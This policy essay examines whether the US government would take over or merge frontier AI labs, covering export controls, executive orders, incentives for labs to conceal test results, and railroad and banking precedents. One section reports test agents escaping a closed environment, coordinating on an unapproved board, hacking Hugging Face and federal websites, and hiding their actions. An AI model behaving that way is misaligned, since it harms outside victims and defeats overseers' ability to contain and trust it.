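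The officials had some reason to be cautious. Fable shares a model with Mythos 5, so anyone who got past all its safeguards would have had a much better hacking tool than the public was supposed to have. Officials had just learned of one bypass and couldn't know whether a worse one would follow, and a temporary restriction is far easier to undo than a merger. A senior official also told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This suggests that the decision was partly about trust in the company, which testing its model would not have measured.

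### The terms of Fable's return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending a standoff that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put at 18 days. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

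Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any future model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards. It agreed to assign technical staff to help the testers, provide computing power for government research, and quickly report serious bypasses of the safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

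That threat makes the promises less voluntary than they sound. Under the June executive order, the government could only invite Anthropic to share its models early. Ten days later, it used export controls to make refusing very expensive for the company. This comes closer to soft nationalization than the executive order, although Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and the right to sell its models.

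OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without a formal order. On 26 June it said it had delayed the model's full public launch at the government's request and would give it only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were still under export controls that morning, so OpenAI had a recent example of what officials could do to a lab that displeased them.

On the day of the letter, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. Congress still hasn't created one. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that later version as available to ordinary subscribers.

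### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be a closed environment. The agents got out and, without any person telling them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Officials had feared this kind of attack from Fable's users.

METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because outside researchers had found them.

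This was much stronger evidence of danger than Amazon's report on Fable, because it involved a real victim and OpenAI had failed to contain its own agents. But the government did less. By 6 August both parties were criticising the government, and Reuters' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) reported that critics blamed the limited response on Trump's links to the technology industry. Favouritism towards OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's agents had hacked other companies too.

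In early September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just rated Critical for hacking. No official is reported to have stopped the release the way Lutnick had stopped Fable. One difference is that OpenAI held back the model's full hacking abilities. It had also voluntarily paused some training, which gave officials less reason to intervene.

On 25 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had tampered with websites at three federal agencies during the summer and that the company hadn't found out until much later. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026) names the agencies as the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department. In June, Commerce had imposed export controls on Fable over a bypass that, as far as Anthropic knew, had harmed nobody.

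Four days after that report, the White House announced an accord with the industry. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

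The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, has said that it is investigating AI companies over the incidents. The commission can demand documents and take companies to court, so the labs can't decline to take part, as they can with the rest of the official response. But the investigation covers what the companies have already done, and an FTC case would punish or restrain them one by one.

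### What can the new machinery compel?

The June executive order created the closest thing the United States has to an official capability threshold. Trump told several agencies, including the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. Their 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. A model that crosses their threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and Lennett reports that the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

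This threshold would be a poor basis for consolidating the labs. It covers only hacking, so a model that could automate AI research or help someone make a pathogen might never cross it. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check the result. And the NSA, which was reportedly already using Mythos against Chinese networks, has its own interest in getting strong hacking models early.

Crossing the threshold also has few consequences. The lab can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days with the model before other partners get it. The order states that it does not create any licensing or permit requirement. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) concludes that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

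| Instrument | What it provides | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Government tests of unreleased models | Nothing that a lab hasn't agreed to |
| June executive order | A secret threshold for hacking skill and up to 30 days of early access | Action by federal agencies, but not by labs |
| Export-control letter | A licence requirement for foreign access | A lab must cut off foreign users and staff or risk prosecution |
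| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Nothing a court would enforce |
| September executive order | A federal policy on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI | Mainly action by federal agencies |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination, and a report within 120 days | Nothing by itself |

Trump signed the September order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on the day of the accord. The order can't compel a private company to act because it has no statute behind it. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an order, apparently this one, tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their documents and on their websites.

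On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Townhall (2026) reports that the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including by using powers the government already has. Its first report is also supposed to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI. The report is due within 120 days, which means by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

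The Force has no power over the labs, but some of its leaders do. Ferguson can investigate them, and Michael has threatened uncooperative labs with export controls. The Force's report could therefore matter more than its formal status suggests, especially if it recommends sending more letters like the one to Anthropic.

So far it has mostly looked for ways to persuade companies. At a meeting in mid-November, its members discussed national standards for labs to report safety incidents, and how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose attacks without fear of being sued. The administration hasn't announced any mandatory reporting. A 2015 law that protects companies when they voluntarily share information about cyberattacks is due to lapse in December.

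The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI. Prosecutors have powers against people who abuse a model, but an agent that escapes from a test without anyone's instructions doesn't fit easily into the task force's work.

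### Officials who disagree in public

None of these bodies has clear authority to say that AI has caused an emergency. That became a practical problem in November, when outages hit air traffic control, Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and an internal NSA network within six days. The companies and agencies each blamed ordinary technical faults, such as a router upgrade or a software bug.

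Asked about or discussing the outages, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed "it's the SI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). Clayton said the government saw no sign of a cyberattack and thought the disruptions came from security upgrades that had gone wrong (Boston 25 News, *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers*). Clayton's account fits what the companies said, and Mullin's remark isn't evidence that AI was responsible.

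But if a consolidation law allowed action after an AI attack on critical infrastructure without naming the official who decides, Mullin and Clayton could each plausibly claim the decision. Mullin's department includes the agency that protects that infrastructure, while Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and chairs the Force. If they disagreed about whether AI was to blame, the labs' lawyers would quote the one who said it wasn't.

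### The shares that Trump wanted

A separate idea from June would have made the government a part-owner of the labs. On 5 June, when reporters asked Trump about stakes in AI companies, he said he wanted to meet the companies to discuss shares that "could be given to the American public". On 10 June he said he would soon invite 12 to 15 executives to talk about giving something back. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter two days later.

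In early July OpenAI reportedly proposed giving the government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that valued the stake at about $42.6 billion. At OpenAI's November valuation, it would be worth about $62.5 billion. Techdirt's Mike Masnick thinks Trump was demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone, and asks who would bear the loss if the value of AI companies fell.

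The idea seems to have stalled. The September accord covers controls and audits but not shares, and neither OpenAI's offer nor Trump's plan is known to have produced a deal. Trump had presented the idea as a way to make the public rich, and OpenAI reportedly hoped its offer would reduce political pressure.

### Why nobody merged the labs

The available law explains some of the difference between the Fable and Hugging Face cases. Export controls govern who gets access to a technology, which roughly matched the stated fear about Fable. They are much less useful when a lab's own agents escape during a test in the United States. Lutnick could have used them to pressure OpenAI anyway, but requiring a licence for foreign users wouldn't have made its test environment more secure.

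Politics probably also explains some of it. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration over military uses of Claude, and an official publicly cited a lack of trust. Still, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and it withdrew the order against Anthropic within three weeks. If it had been determined to take control of Anthropic, it could have kept the order in place and demanded more.

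The six companies that signed the accord remained separate businesses. Officials restricted releases one lab at a time. When they cut off access to Fable, they left Anthropic's rivals free to sell models that could apparently find the same flaws. They didn't move chips from one company to another, put model weights under guard or ask researchers from different labs to work together. After judging models dangerous, the government has taken one off the market for 18 days and delayed the launch of another, but no labs have merged as a result.

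Three episodes in one year are too few to establish what the government would do after an attack that killed people. Political conditions are also changing, as Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, about a month before the Force's report is due. They may well demand stricter oversight of each company, including mandatory testing or incident reports, but the labs would still compete with one another.

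## How would labs behave if they expected to be taken over?

The labs have had a year of hints that the government might want more than voluntary tests. Around the start of October, President Trump revived the idea of taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale lists possible nationalization among the political risks (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

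A capability threshold in law would give labs something more definite to plan around, because they would know which test result could trigger a takeover. They might respond in at least eight ways, long before any takeover happened. Only two of these, staying below the threshold and investing less, could plausibly make the public safer.

### What a lab might do before the threshold

If a lab expected to lose its business in two years, it would want to earn as much as possible first. It could release models sooner and spend less on safety research that would be useful only after the takeover. It would have another reason to hurry if the government was likely to build the merged project around the leading lab, as in AI 2027, because the second-placed lab would lose its chips. The labs might then take their biggest risks just before the threshold, when their models were most capable.

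A lab might instead stop just short of the threshold. If the threshold were 160 hours on METR's scale, the lab could hold its best model at 150 and stay independent. This would make people safer as long as the test measured the real danger. But the lab would have a reason to hold back only on the skill being tested. Under the government's June threshold for hacking, for example, it could still put all its effort into automating AI research. It could also collect the chips, data and methods for a much stronger model, then pass the threshold by a wide margin in a single training run. Officials would then have less time to act than if the lab had improved its models steadily.

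Pretending to be below the threshold is much more dangerous than staying below it. A lab could show testers an earlier version of a model, limit the computing power the model may use on each task, or keep the strongest version for its own staff. It would then have a dangerous model that nobody outside the lab was guarding. Candour can already hurt a lab. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Fortune (2026) reported that after the Fable order, Defense Secretary Hegseth posted that every passing day proved he had been right to expel the company. A lab that expects officials to use its admissions against it will be slower to volunteer a bad result.

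Other labs might exaggerate their models' capabilities, particularly if the government offered money or chips to a national champion. jhallard expects labs that compete for government favour to concentrate on what officials can measure, such as benchmark positions, compliance checklists and audit trails. Officials would find it harder to see what keeps a lab at the front, such as how quickly its researchers turn an insight into the next model. A trailing lab that hoped to run the merged project could therefore train its model to score highly on the official test, setting off a false alarm that led the government to merge its stronger rivals into that project.

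Moving abroad would put part of a lab beyond the reach of an American order. People can move within weeks, but a data centre takes much longer to build, and the Commerce Department could refuse licences to export weights or chips. In one of jhallard's four possible futures, American researchers choose to work elsewhere, and the United States loses its lead over China without any spying. The effect on safety would depend on the host country. British ministers could seek powers over a lab in London, but a government that mainly wanted the investment might not supervise the lab at all.

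A lab, or one angry employee, could also publish the model weights, and the government couldn't recall them afterward. A profitable lab wouldn't normally give away its main product, but it has less to lose if the government is about to take that product for little money. Some researchers might sincerely prefer everyone to have the model rather than the government alone. If the model really had crossed a danger threshold, this would be the worst of the eight responses, because anyone with enough chips could use its hacking or biological capabilities.

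Investors might put up less money. The day after the Fable order, Duprey (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* that breakthroughs may be worth less than investors assume if crossing a threshold brings restrictions. Slower progress could be safer, for the reasons supporters of pacing give. But a lab short of money might cut security staff before cutting training runs, and Chinese labs would have no reason to slow down with it.

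Finally, a lab could make itself harder to seize by signing long leases, selling shares to pension funds and putting its models inside hospitals and banks. These steps would not make its models less dangerous, and they would also make a pause harder. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that once tens of millions of households hold the labs' shares through pension and index funds, investors will join the companies in fighting any slowdown.

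### When does hiding a result pay?

Here is a toy model of under-reporting, with invented numbers in billions of dollars. A lab worth V has crossed the threshold and knows it, but officials don't. If the lab reports the result, the government takes it over and pays the owners a share c of its value, so they lose (1 − c)V. If it conceals the result, officials discover this with probability q, take the lab over on the same terms and impose a penalty F. Otherwise the owners keep the whole company. Either way, the lab earns an extra profit m from the delay. Concealing pays if

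(1 − q)(1 − c)V + m − qF > 0.

The first term is the loss the owners can expect to avoid, and the last is the penalty they can expect to pay. In the table, m stays at 5 and the other numbers vary.

| Case | V | c | q | F | Gain from concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50 | +25 |
| Better compensation | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50 | −15 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50 | −10 |
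| Better compensation, but a lab worth twice as much | 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50 | +5 |
| Better compensation, but a small fine | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.365 | +25 |

With the starting numbers, the lab is better off telling the truth if compensation exceeds 82.5% of its value. A lab worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, would need more than 91%. If valuations keep rising, a law that deters concealment when Congress passes it might not deter it a year later.

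The small fine in the last row comes from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would charge a developer at least $1 million a day ($365 million a year) for breaking its rules. With that fine, the lab would gain by hiding the result even if the government compensated its owners in full, because the extra profit from the delay would exceed the expected fine. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine would make even less difference.

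If c is above 1, the owners gain from a takeover. Suppose a lab's business is worth 1,000 but its owners expect to pay 300 in lawsuits, which makes the company worth 700 to them. If the government takes over the lawsuits and pays 800 for the company, c is about 1.14. The owners would then want officials to conclude that the lab had crossed the threshold, and might exaggerate its abilities to convince them.

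The model treats a lab as one person who cares only about money. Some executives would report a dangerous AI system because it frightened them. Others might hide one even if shareholders would be fully compensated, because a founder may care more about running the company than about owning it.

### What happened when banks faced a threshold

Bank regulators have had a closure threshold since the 1990s. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, and some of them made risky loans because their owners had little left to lose. Congress responded in 1991 with rules called prompt corrective action, which sort banks into five categories by their capital, the money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to. A bank in the third category must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. Once a bank's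 tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they can justify another course.

These rules include most of what the AI plans leave out: a numerical threshold, someone to decide, a deadline and a response. They still performed badly in the 2008 financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed them in *Bank Regulation* (2011) and found they hadn't prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that failed after going through the process because its capital had fallen cost the fund money.

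The main reason was that capital is a late signal, since a bank can look sound until it admits that its loans have gone bad. The auditors found that other indicators, such as poor earnings and heavy lending to one sector, gave earlier warning, and they recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. A lab has similar control over when its results become visible, because it decides when and how thoroughly to test an unreleased model.

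A regulator can also help a company avoid crossing a threshold. In May 2008 the mortgage lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. An official at its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let the bank count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept IndyMac in the top capital category for that quarter. IndyMac failed in July, costing the deposit insurance fund billions of dollars. The Treasury's inspector general later exposed the backdating. CAISI might be similarly tempted if it had spent years building good relations with a lab that a score of 50.2% would now destroy.

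Regulators and other experts told the auditors that the threshold did encourage banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But banks had a weaker motive to cheat than AI labs would. By the time a bank's capital is down to 2% of its assets, its shareholders have lost most of their money and have little left to lose from closure. A lab would reach its threshold by building its best model yet, when its owners might have more to lose than ever.

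Officials can also lose a source of information even if nobody hides anything. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies what happens when a regulator uses a bank's share price to decide whether to step in. The price already reflects the action investors expect the regulator to take. For example, suppose a weak bank would be worth 60 alone but 80 with the regulator's help, while a healthy bank is worth 80 alone. If investors expect the regulator to help only the weak bank, both trade at 80, and the price no longer shows which one needs help. The paper concludes that regulators need good information of their own to learn much from prices.

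If investors expect a government takeover, officials can't rely on a jump in Anthropic's share price, which has been public only since 19 November, to alert them to a breakthrough. Suppose a secret breakthrough would raise the company's value from $2 trillion to $2.4 trillion, but investors who hear of it are sure that the government will then take the company over for $2 trillion. They won't pay more than that, so the price won't move.

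### The evidence from AI labs

There is much less evidence about the labs themselves, because no lab has faced a law under which the government would take it over at a set level of capability. The most tempting example is Anthropic's change to its pause pledge. The company had promised to stop development if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but it removed that promise from the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

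Competition is a more likely explanation for the change than Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, which came the same day, because the new condition refers to competitors. The company is unlikely to have rewritten the whole policy in response to one meeting, and Hegseth was demanding different contract terms, which had nothing to do with a pause. Whatever the cause, the change shows that a lab can withdraw a burdensome commitment before it has to honour it. A lab couldn't repeal a threshold in law by itself, though it could lobby Congress to raise it.

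OpenAI, however, has warned about its own models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company was treating that model as High for hacking as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, less than two months after the government had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable. Seeing a competitor restricted for 18 days didn't stop OpenAI from reporting. But OpenAI had chosen most of the consequences of its own label, and a reputation for having the most powerful model can attract customers. In the toy model, it had little to lose by reporting, so its behaviour is much weaker evidence of what a lab would do if it might lose the whole company.

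Palantir's Alex Karp claims that the labs want a takeover, which in the toy model means that c is above 1. In June he said that full nationalization would become the left's mainstream position within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). On 17 September he told CNBC that labs such as Anthropic would welcome it because they want the government to cap their liability and only nationalization can do that, as summarised in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026). Otherwise, he said in the interview, every one of his clients would sue (quoted in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*).

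The liability could be large. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If expected claims came close to the company's value, its owners might accept almost any deal that removed the liability.

But Karp presented no document or conversation in which a lab asked for this. He was guessing at motives, and his company sells software to many of the same customers as the labs. He also told CNBC that if a lab offered the government half its business, the value of the business would fall several-fold, which its owners would probably not want. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said he is uneasy about private companies controlling AI, but he prefers joint governance to control by the government alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*).

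Karp also suggested that fear of liability might keep the labs off the stock market. Anthropic published its prospectus five weeks later and sold its shares in November. Amir (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO*, reports that Karp expects liability to prevent OpenAI from ever listing. OpenAI has postponed its share sale, but this is weak evidence for his theory because a company might delay for many reasons. Il Foglio interprets the postponement as a sign of a weaker financial outlook.

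Anthropic's share sale shows how many others can come to have money at stake in a lab, whatever its motives. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of the company at the offering price. According to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the public offering for small investors. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also expects to pay its competitor SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available. If officials took Anthropic over for less than its market value, they would be taking money from its suppliers, its rivals and the public.

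That doesn't prove Anthropic sold shares to defend itself against seizure. It had about $70 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, which is reason enough to raise money. A listing may even make concealment harder, because American securities law forbids listed companies to mislead investors about important facts. If Anthropic publicly denied crossing a threshold it knew it had crossed, it could face shareholder lawsuits and a case from the Securities and Exchange Commission, as well as the penalty for breaking the AI law.

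The sale is also the best available test of whether investors are holding back. jhallard predicted that merely showing nationalization was possible would make investors revalue the whole industry. By November, investors had seen Hegseth's ultimatum, the Fable order and Trump's remarks about stakes. The prospectus also warned that restrictions like June's might return, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic still increased its offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and priced them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78.

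Investors clearly weren't expecting an imminent takeover at a low price, but they might have allowed for a small chance of one. A 10% chance of a takeover at 70% of the company's value would reduce the price they'd pay by only 3%. Analysts' estimates ranged from $92 to a two-year target of $155, so nobody could detect a discount that small. The sale also doesn't show what investors would do if Congress passed a threshold law.

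### Making honesty cheaper

The toy model suggests starting with compensation, since a lab has less reason to hide a result if its owners will be paid nearly everything the company is worth. The government could base the payment on the average share price over the six months before the finding, so that a fall on the day of the announcement or a sudden rise would hardly affect what the owners received. To avoid bailing out the owners, Congress could keep them liable for harm the lab caused before the takeover and hold back part of the payment until courts had settled the claims. Founders would still lose control, so a fixed date for returning the company might matter more to them than a higher price.

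Penalties should grow with the company. If the fine is a fraction f of the lab's value and the extra profit from delay is small enough to ignore, the lab is better off being honest when

f > (1 − q)(1 − c) / q.

With an 80% chance of detection and 70% compensation, any fine above 7.5% of the company's value is enough. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 30%. A fine that large might ruin the company and provoke a long fight in court, so improving detection would be better.

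Much of that depends on employees. Suppose 160 people at a lab know about a hidden result, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^160, or about 80%. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 96%. In the first row of the table above, that would turn a gain of $25 billion from concealment into an expected loss of $31 billion. The law would have to override confidentiality agreements and name an office that could receive secret material. It might also need to offer rewards, because many employees own shares and would lose money by reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the large penalties their information leads to.

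Labs could undermine whistleblower protection by telling fewer people. If only 15 people knew the secret, the chance of one of them reporting it would be just 26%, even with strong protection. jhallard thinks labs may end up with about that many executives in charge of largely automated research. Officials would therefore need the protection most as research became more automated, just as it became less useful.

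Outside evaluators don't need an insider to speak up, as long as they can see more than the lab chooses to show them. They would need legal access to unreleased models and records of how much computing each training run used, and they should confirm that the weights they test are the ones the lab's own researchers use. If CAISI paid the evaluators and moved them between labs every year or two, they would be less likely to accommodate the labs the way IndyMac's regulator accommodated the bank.

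Rivals and suppliers can provide evidence too, as Amazon did with Fable. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Each lab therefore has a reason to expose danger at another, but it may also want a competitor shut down. Officials should treat a rival's report as grounds for a test and require independent evidence before acting on it.

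Graded steps reduce what a lab loses by reporting a result truthfully. Suppose the first threshold requires only that the lab put its weights under guard, and that this costs the owners $20 billion, or 2% of a company worth $1 trillion. With the starting values for detection and the fine, hiding the result would leave the lab $31 billion worse off on average than reporting it. Guards would also make it harder to publish the weights or move them abroad later. Banks similarly face increasing restrictions before closure.

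But a lab will consider where the milder steps might lead. If it sees a 30% chance that guarding the weights will lead to a takeover at 70% compensation, it still does $13 billion better by being honest, but at a 60% chance it does $5 billion better by concealing the result. The milder steps therefore work best if they don't lead automatically to the harsher ones. Congress could require a separate finding for each step and let a lab return to a milder step once it had fixed the problem. Officials would also learn which labs report bad results when little is at stake, but they shouldn't rely too heavily on that record, because a lab could be honest about small matters for years and still hide a result that would end its independence.

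## Would a merger ordered in a hurry work?

Even if every lab reports its results honestly and an official declares on time that a model has crossed the threshold, the government still has to turn companies that have competed for years into one working organisation. Officials could stop the labs' training runs within days, but getting the staff to build a model together would probably take most of a year. A hurried merger would therefore suit a government that wanted to halt frontier AI much better than one that wanted to stay ahead in it.

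### What the new project would have to combine

Model weights are the easiest part to move. Labs don't usually publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy in under half an hour. Engineers couldn't combine three labs' weights into one better model, though. They can average the weights of models that started as copies of the same network, but models from different labs have different designs, so their weights don't correspond. The project could run the three models side by side and use each to check the others, but it would have to train a new model to get a joint one.

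Data centres might change hands within weeks, as jhallard estimates, but the engineers taking them over might not know the chips. Google trains on processors of its own design, OpenAI mainly on Nvidia's, and Anthropic on chips from Google, Nvidia and Amazon. Software tuned for one kind can run badly on another, or not at all. The chips in a large training run also exchange results constantly, so three clusters in different states wouldn't automatically work as one cluster three times the size. At first the extra capacity would be most useful for work that divides easily, such as safety experiments. The labs also rent much of their compute under separate contracts, so the project would need the owner's agreement or a legal order for each site.

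Code and research methods are harder to share than chips. jhallard points out that a lab would immediately know how to use a competitor's chips, while a method that improves one lab's models may depend on design choices that other labs never made. Customer data also raises a legal problem, because lawyers would have to check what each lab had promised its customers before anyone pooled the data.

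Google's merger of its two AI groups gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Google combined Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, announced their joint family of models, Gemini, in December, and released the largest version the following February. The two groups already had the same owner and the same kind of chips, and they weren't forced together in an emergency, so eight to ten months is probably closer to the fastest case than to the typical one. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, a competitor outside the project could quadruple the time horizon of its models in eight.

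If the government classified the work, many researchers couldn't start. A full Top Secret clearance often takes six months or more, and people who aren't American citizens generally can't get one. jhallard notes that a significant share of lab staff have work visas or dual citizenship. Officials in a hurry can waive the rules. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered his security officers to clear the physicist Robert Oppenheimer despite their doubts, and Oppenheimer's laboratory built the bomb. But the project also accepted Klaus Fuchs on British assurances, and he gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

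The times in this table are rough estimates, and many of the steps could overlap.

| Part | Possible within days | Slower step | Time for the slower step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy them to a guarded site | Train a joint successor | Six months or more |
| Compute | Stop training runs and claim capacity | Adapt software to unfamiliar chips | Weeks to months |
| Code and data | Let each team read the others' code | Agree on one design and one set of tools | Three to nine months |
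| Clearances | Issue waivers | Investigate each person fully | Six months or more |
| Staff | Ask people to stay and offer them money | Build teams that trust one another | Unknown |

### Can the government take what people know?

jhallard thinks the staff would decide the outcome. In the thought experiment about one coerced lab, nobody resigns at first. People stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long as usual to retrain the model. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Managers reorganise their teams, which slows everyone else. Classified work then splits the remaining staff into people who may know about it and people who may not. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

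If people did leave in that order, a merger in the name of safety would lose its safety researchers first. But the thought experiment is about an order to remove a model's refusals, and these researchers might react differently to an order to slow down.

That experiment also leaves the lab's competitors open, so anyone who resigns can join one of them. If the government merged all the frontier labs, a researcher who left would have to join a start-up, a university or a foreign lab, or retire. Some could afford to retire, since jhallard says a surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Even so, the frontier would be less likely to move to another American company. But the merged project might improve more slowly. jhallard expects a lab that the government chooses as its champion to slow down once its rivals give up, because competition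 made it improve so quickly.

Meta's return to the leading group and DeepSeek's success with a small staff suggest that frontier knowledge spreads more easily than the essay claims. If a few specialists held irreplaceable knowledge, fewer companies could keep up. But both companies relied on people who wanted to work there, so their success is weak evidence of how well people would work under orders.

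Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a partial test of the thought experiment. The company led the Artificial Analysis index by November despite its exclusion from defence work and the Fable order. But in the thought experiment, the decline starts when officials make researchers build something they object to, and officials never did that at Anthropic.

Automation may weaken the researchers' position just as models become dangerous. In one of the futures that jhallard describes, perhaps the most likely in the long run, the government waits until AI does most of the research and then deals with the few executives in charge. Relying less on researchers would lower K, the cost of merging, while the labs' growing contracts would raise it. The government would have to wait a while, though, because Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026. A project that started soon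 would still need most of the researchers.

The government could persuade some researchers to stay by matching their pay, keeping the managers they trust and promising a date for returning the labs to private ownership. It wouldn't need to do any of this just to halt training, since a researcher who resigns can't restart a training run in a guarded data centre.

### How the government merged the railroads

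The closest American precedent for merging competing companies in an emergency is President Woodrow Wilson's takeover of most of the country's railroads in December 1917. William McAdoo, Wilson's treasury secretary, ran them as director general. A year before the takeover, 2,905 companies owned or controlled the lines and employed about 1.7 million people, according to his *Report to the President* (McAdoo, 1918). Only 185 of the companies operated major systems.

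After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads first tried to cooperate on their own, and five executives set up a board to coordinate traffic. Pooling, or sharing traffic between companies, might have helped, but federal rules prohibited it, and the attorney general refused to promise that he wouldn't prosecute, according to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*. As much as 85% of freight in some regions carried a priority label, which made the labels useless. By the end of the year, railroad managers were asking the government to run the lines as one system. The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements could now remove the legal obstacle to cooperation, but priority labels could easily become useless again if a dozen agencies issued priority orders for the same chips.

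Wilson had the kind of statute that Truman lacked in 1952. An army spending law of 29 August 1916 let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. Congress didn't settle the railroads' compensation or set an end date for federal control until it passed the Federal Control Act on 21 March 1918, 12 weeks after the takeover. McAdoo complained that all his plans had been tentative until then. Under the Act, pending antitrust cases continued, and existing laws still applied unless they conflicted with federal control. Financial History (2024) describes the Act as suspending all antitrust laws, which is broader than its text.

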